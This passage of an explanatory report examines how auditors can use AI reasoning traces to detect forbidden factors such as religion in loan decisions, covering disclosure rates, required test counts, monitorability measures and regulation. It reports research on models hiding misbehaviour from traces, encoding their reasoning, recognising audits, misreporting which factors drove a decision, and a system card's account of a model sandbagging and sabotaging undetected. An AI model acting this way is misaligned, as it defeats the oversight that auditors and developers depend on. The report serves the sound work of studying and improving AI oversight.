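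The value of d is not necessarily close to 1, because a competent reader can miss what a trace reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that automated readers can fail even with a great deal of help. Three reasoning models analysed computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer.

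The jury chose the right label for 42% of DeepSeek 14B's analyses, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling them all correct. Across the three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For example, it accepted a model's claim that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate the space it needed for some text. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

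Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that required quotations from the code. The jury then accepted almost no analysis as correct, so its errors shifted from accepting wrong analyses to rejecting correct ones. Two human annotators with the same information agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15.

Judging a security analysis is harder than noticing that a trace mentions religion, so we can't infer d for a loan audit from the jury's record. The record does show why auditors should measure d. If an auditor caught disclosed factors only 12% of the time (4 in 34), about 1,790 of the 2,000 affected decisions would go undetected even with a disclosure rate of 0.90.

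Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, but point out that agreement with people can't certify a monitor that may be better than people. To check a supposed security flaw, researchers could run the attack and see whether it works. Similarly, a loan auditor can change the applicant's religion and run the model again to see whether its decision changes.

An outside auditor may also see only a summary of the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys what AI companies let outsiders inspect, OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries instead of raw traces. A summary can leave out hesitations and changes of mind, and could also leave out a forbidden factor. If summaries kept 95% of the disclosures in the original traces, missed decisions in the main example would rise from 290 to about 376.

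### Why averages are not enough

Two models with the same average can fail in very different ways, as models A and B did when one ignored its trace in a fixed group of cases. An average disclosure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 affected decisions rest on the applicant's age, which the traces disclose 97% of the time, and 200 rest on religion, which they disclose 27% of the time. The average disclosure rate is 90%, and the auditor misses 200 decisions. Of these, 146 involve religion, so the auditor misses 73% of the religious discrimination. An auditor should therefore set a minimum disclosure rate for each forbidden factor.

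Failures may also be more common in the decisions that auditors most want to examine. Many audits begin with complaints, so they will tend to include more wrong decisions than a random sample would. In Angdembay and colleagues' analysis of expert-labelled traces, GPT-4o mini ranked a faithful trace above an unfaithful one 83% of the time when the answers were right, but only 68% when they were wrong. For wrong answers, none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance. The experts' labels may be mistaken, but a test of mostly correct decisions could still give auditors too much confidence.

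Auditors can make clustering worse if they use the model's own account to decide what to check. In one question from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), two people interviewed for an engineering job. Helen did badly on the mathematics part while John did well, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had to say who was good at maths. Its answer depended on their gender, their qualifications and how the question was framed. When it rated the importance of each factor, it gave gender and qualifications zero and exaggerated two factors that had no effect. If auditors test factors in proportion to such ratings, they will never test gender. The paper's remedy is to test every factor at a minimum rate, whatever the model reports.

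That minimum has to be large enough to detect effects that matter. With 1,000 tests and a floor of 5%, each factor gets at least 50 tests. If changing gender alters 10% of decisions, 50 tests have a 99% chance of finding at least one change. If it alters 2%, the chance is 64%, and the auditor would need 149 tests to reach 95%. These figures assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same application. If its answers vary, some decisions will change by chance, and the auditor needs to compare the number of changes in each direction, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. They tested each factor on up to 2,500 applications.

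A disclosure rate can also go out of date. Training can make traces more open about what influenced the answer, as Hase and Potts showed, but it can also make them less open. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) lists several examples from other research:

- When developers penalised bad reasoning in traces, models continued to cheat but wrote harmless-looking traces.
- When they penalised particular strings of text, models encoded their reasoning.
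- Models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces.

A bank that penalised its model for mentioning religion could lower v without reducing religion's effect on its decisions. This would make the audit less reliable even though the traces looked better. An audit certificate should therefore name the version of the model that the auditor tested, and the auditor should test the model again after an update.

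Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asked models to classify hiring prompts that were part of a fairness audit. Two of them, Sonnet 5 and Terra, identified every openly presented audit as a fairness test. When the audits were disguised, Sonnet 5 identified 48% and Terra 71%, and with a third form of presentation the figures fell to 10% and 44%. The models had to choose from a fixed list of answers, which may have made them suspect a test when they otherwise wouldn't have. A model may also recognise a test without changing its decisions or its traces. But an auditor can easily reduce the risk by making test applications look like ordinary ones.

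### How many tests an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, this is roughly 3/p. A single failure raises the number considerably.

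| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The first row corresponds to a vd of 0.975 and requires 119 tests, each on a decision known to rest on a forbidden factor. If such decisions make up 2% of the total, the auditor would have to examine about 5,950 ordinary decisions to find 119 of them. Planting forbidden factors in applications would be quicker, but traces may disclose planted factors more or less often than natural ones, as disclosure in Young's experiment varied widely with the kind of hint.

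A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1.25%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 119 tests without a miss. An auditor who wants a good system to pass most of the time has to run more tests and allow a few misses. The alternative is to accept only systems that are much better than the limit requires.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Auditors often write several versions of one application, and a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 300 applications in ten versions each, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but far from enough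 to rule out 0.1%.

An auditor who needs assurance about separate groups has to test each one. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each of ten districts takes 299 tests per district, or 2,990 in total. Computers can easily run this many tests on a loan model. Testing a medical model this many times would be much harder if doctors had to check that each altered case was realistic.

### Measuring monitorability instead

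Some researchers think auditors should care less about faithfulness and more about monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer a property of interest from the trace, so it depends on both the model and the monitor. The trace only has to let the monitor detect the property; as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out, it doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its decision.

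An auditor looking for forbidden factors needs to know the overall detection rate, which a monitorability test can measure directly. This rate includes both vd, the share of affected decisions that the auditor catches through disclosure, and the share in which the auditor infers an undisclosed factor. Measuring v and d separately is still useful afterwards, because it shows whether to improve the traces or the auditor.

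A high detection rate doesn't prove that the trace helped. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek 14B exam questions with a false hint from an authority, such as a Stanford professor, then asked GPT-5.4 to identify the answers that the hint had changed. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 answers correctly, including the 11 that had changed. But it also saw the correct answer to each question. Every changed answer matched the hint and every unchanged one was correct, so checking only the final answers would have given the same score.

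*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring uplift, the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace minus that of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. If these were 85% and 70%, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. An auditor normally sees the decision too, so the fairest comparison would show it to both monitors.

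*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead scores the trace itself on legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. These scores are easy to collect, but they are less suited to audits meant to establish what decided an outcome. For example, a trace that cites debts to justify a refusal could get full marks for coverage even if religion decided the outcome, because the debts alone would be enough to support a refusal.

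The most optimistic evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It gave models clues to questions that they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. METR argues that even a trace that is unfaithful in some respects can be highly informative, particularly about complex behaviour that the model can't carry out without writing down its work.

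Auditors should expect reasoning traces to reveal complicated misconduct, such as an elaborate plan to cheat, more reliably than simple bias. A model may need several written steps to carry out such a plan, but it doesn't need them to use a loan applicant's religion, since one sentence in the application can change the decision. Traces therefore offer little assurance to someone auditing loans for discrimination.

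Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for monitoring as long as they reveal some information about malicious intent. They also consider a medical version of METR's argument. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explain it with textbook knowledge, and the explanation could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They reply that such explanations could encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. Both points seem right because they concern different tasks. The doctor is checking one diagnosis, but an auditor who wants to know when the model will go wrong needs to know that it copies from similar cases.

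### What system cards, laws and standards require

Developers have started to report monitorability when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

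*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage of the card that describes the decline as a decrease in the extent to which the trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, which corresponds to a fall in v in the formula. This happened even though OpenAI judged Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor and treats preserving monitorability as a core research goal. A model can therefore misbehave less often while becoming harder to audit. If b fell from 2% to 1% but vd fell from 0.855 to 0.60, the auditor would miss 400 decisions in 100,000 instead of 290.

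OpenAI says the findings show the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading models' traces. The shorter *Safety overview* (2026) that it published with the card reports the decline but sets no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people affected by certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't specify what share of explanations must be faithful or how to measure this. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which audits hiring systems, argues that where people may be owed an explanation, the accuracy of a system's reported assessments becomes a legal compliance issue.

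The same audit checks whether the assessments and reasons are consistent with the applicant's résumé and with the permissions in force. It explicitly does not establish whether they reflect the model's internal computation, so it does not test faithfulness. A check of this kind would catch a model that invented a qualification, but it would miss a lender's model that refused an applicant because of religion and cited their real debts, since those debts appear in the application.

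Researchers have proposed standards, mostly for reporting. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence of reasoning test whether those traces represent the model's decision process and publish the result. Barez and colleagues go further for critical fields and want tests to accompany every trace used as an explanation, but they write that "which guarantees to meet remain open questions."

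Arcuschin and colleagues come closest to a numerical cut-off. They counted a factor as unmentioned if traces cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions it changed. They chose this figure to allow for errors by the language model that checked the traces, and it would be far too lenient as a pass mark. If traces disclosed a factor in 31% of the decisions it changed, the search would no longer flag it, but an auditor who caught 95% of the disclosed cases would still miss 71% of the affected decisions.

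Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a "licensing statement" to any claim about overseeing a model through its traces. The statement names the property claimed and the material examined, and marks each link in the argument, such as the one from the trace to the answer, as supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion is licensed if evidence supports every necessary link, licensed conditionally if some links are only assumed, and not licensed if any link is unsupported.

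Their example is a university that wants to use DeepSeek 14B as a tutor and worries that it defers to false claims of authority:

| Proposed use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer | Not licensed | 73% of traces mention the authority, but the tests did not establish that the traces match the model's computation |
| Treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning | Conditionally licensed | Nobody has yet tested this by editing the traces |
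| Using the monitor to flag answers that the authority changed, in similar cases | Licensed | The monitor was right in all 22 cases |

The statement is an improvement because it stops an auditor from using evidence for one task to justify another. But a use can be called "supported" on very weak evidence. Only 11 of the 22 cases were changed answers, and catching all 11 shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is no higher than 24%. A university that could tolerate missing one changed answer in 100 would need 299 such cases without a miss to have the same confidence. A licensing statement for a high-stakes use should therefore also give the highest failure rate consistent with the test results.
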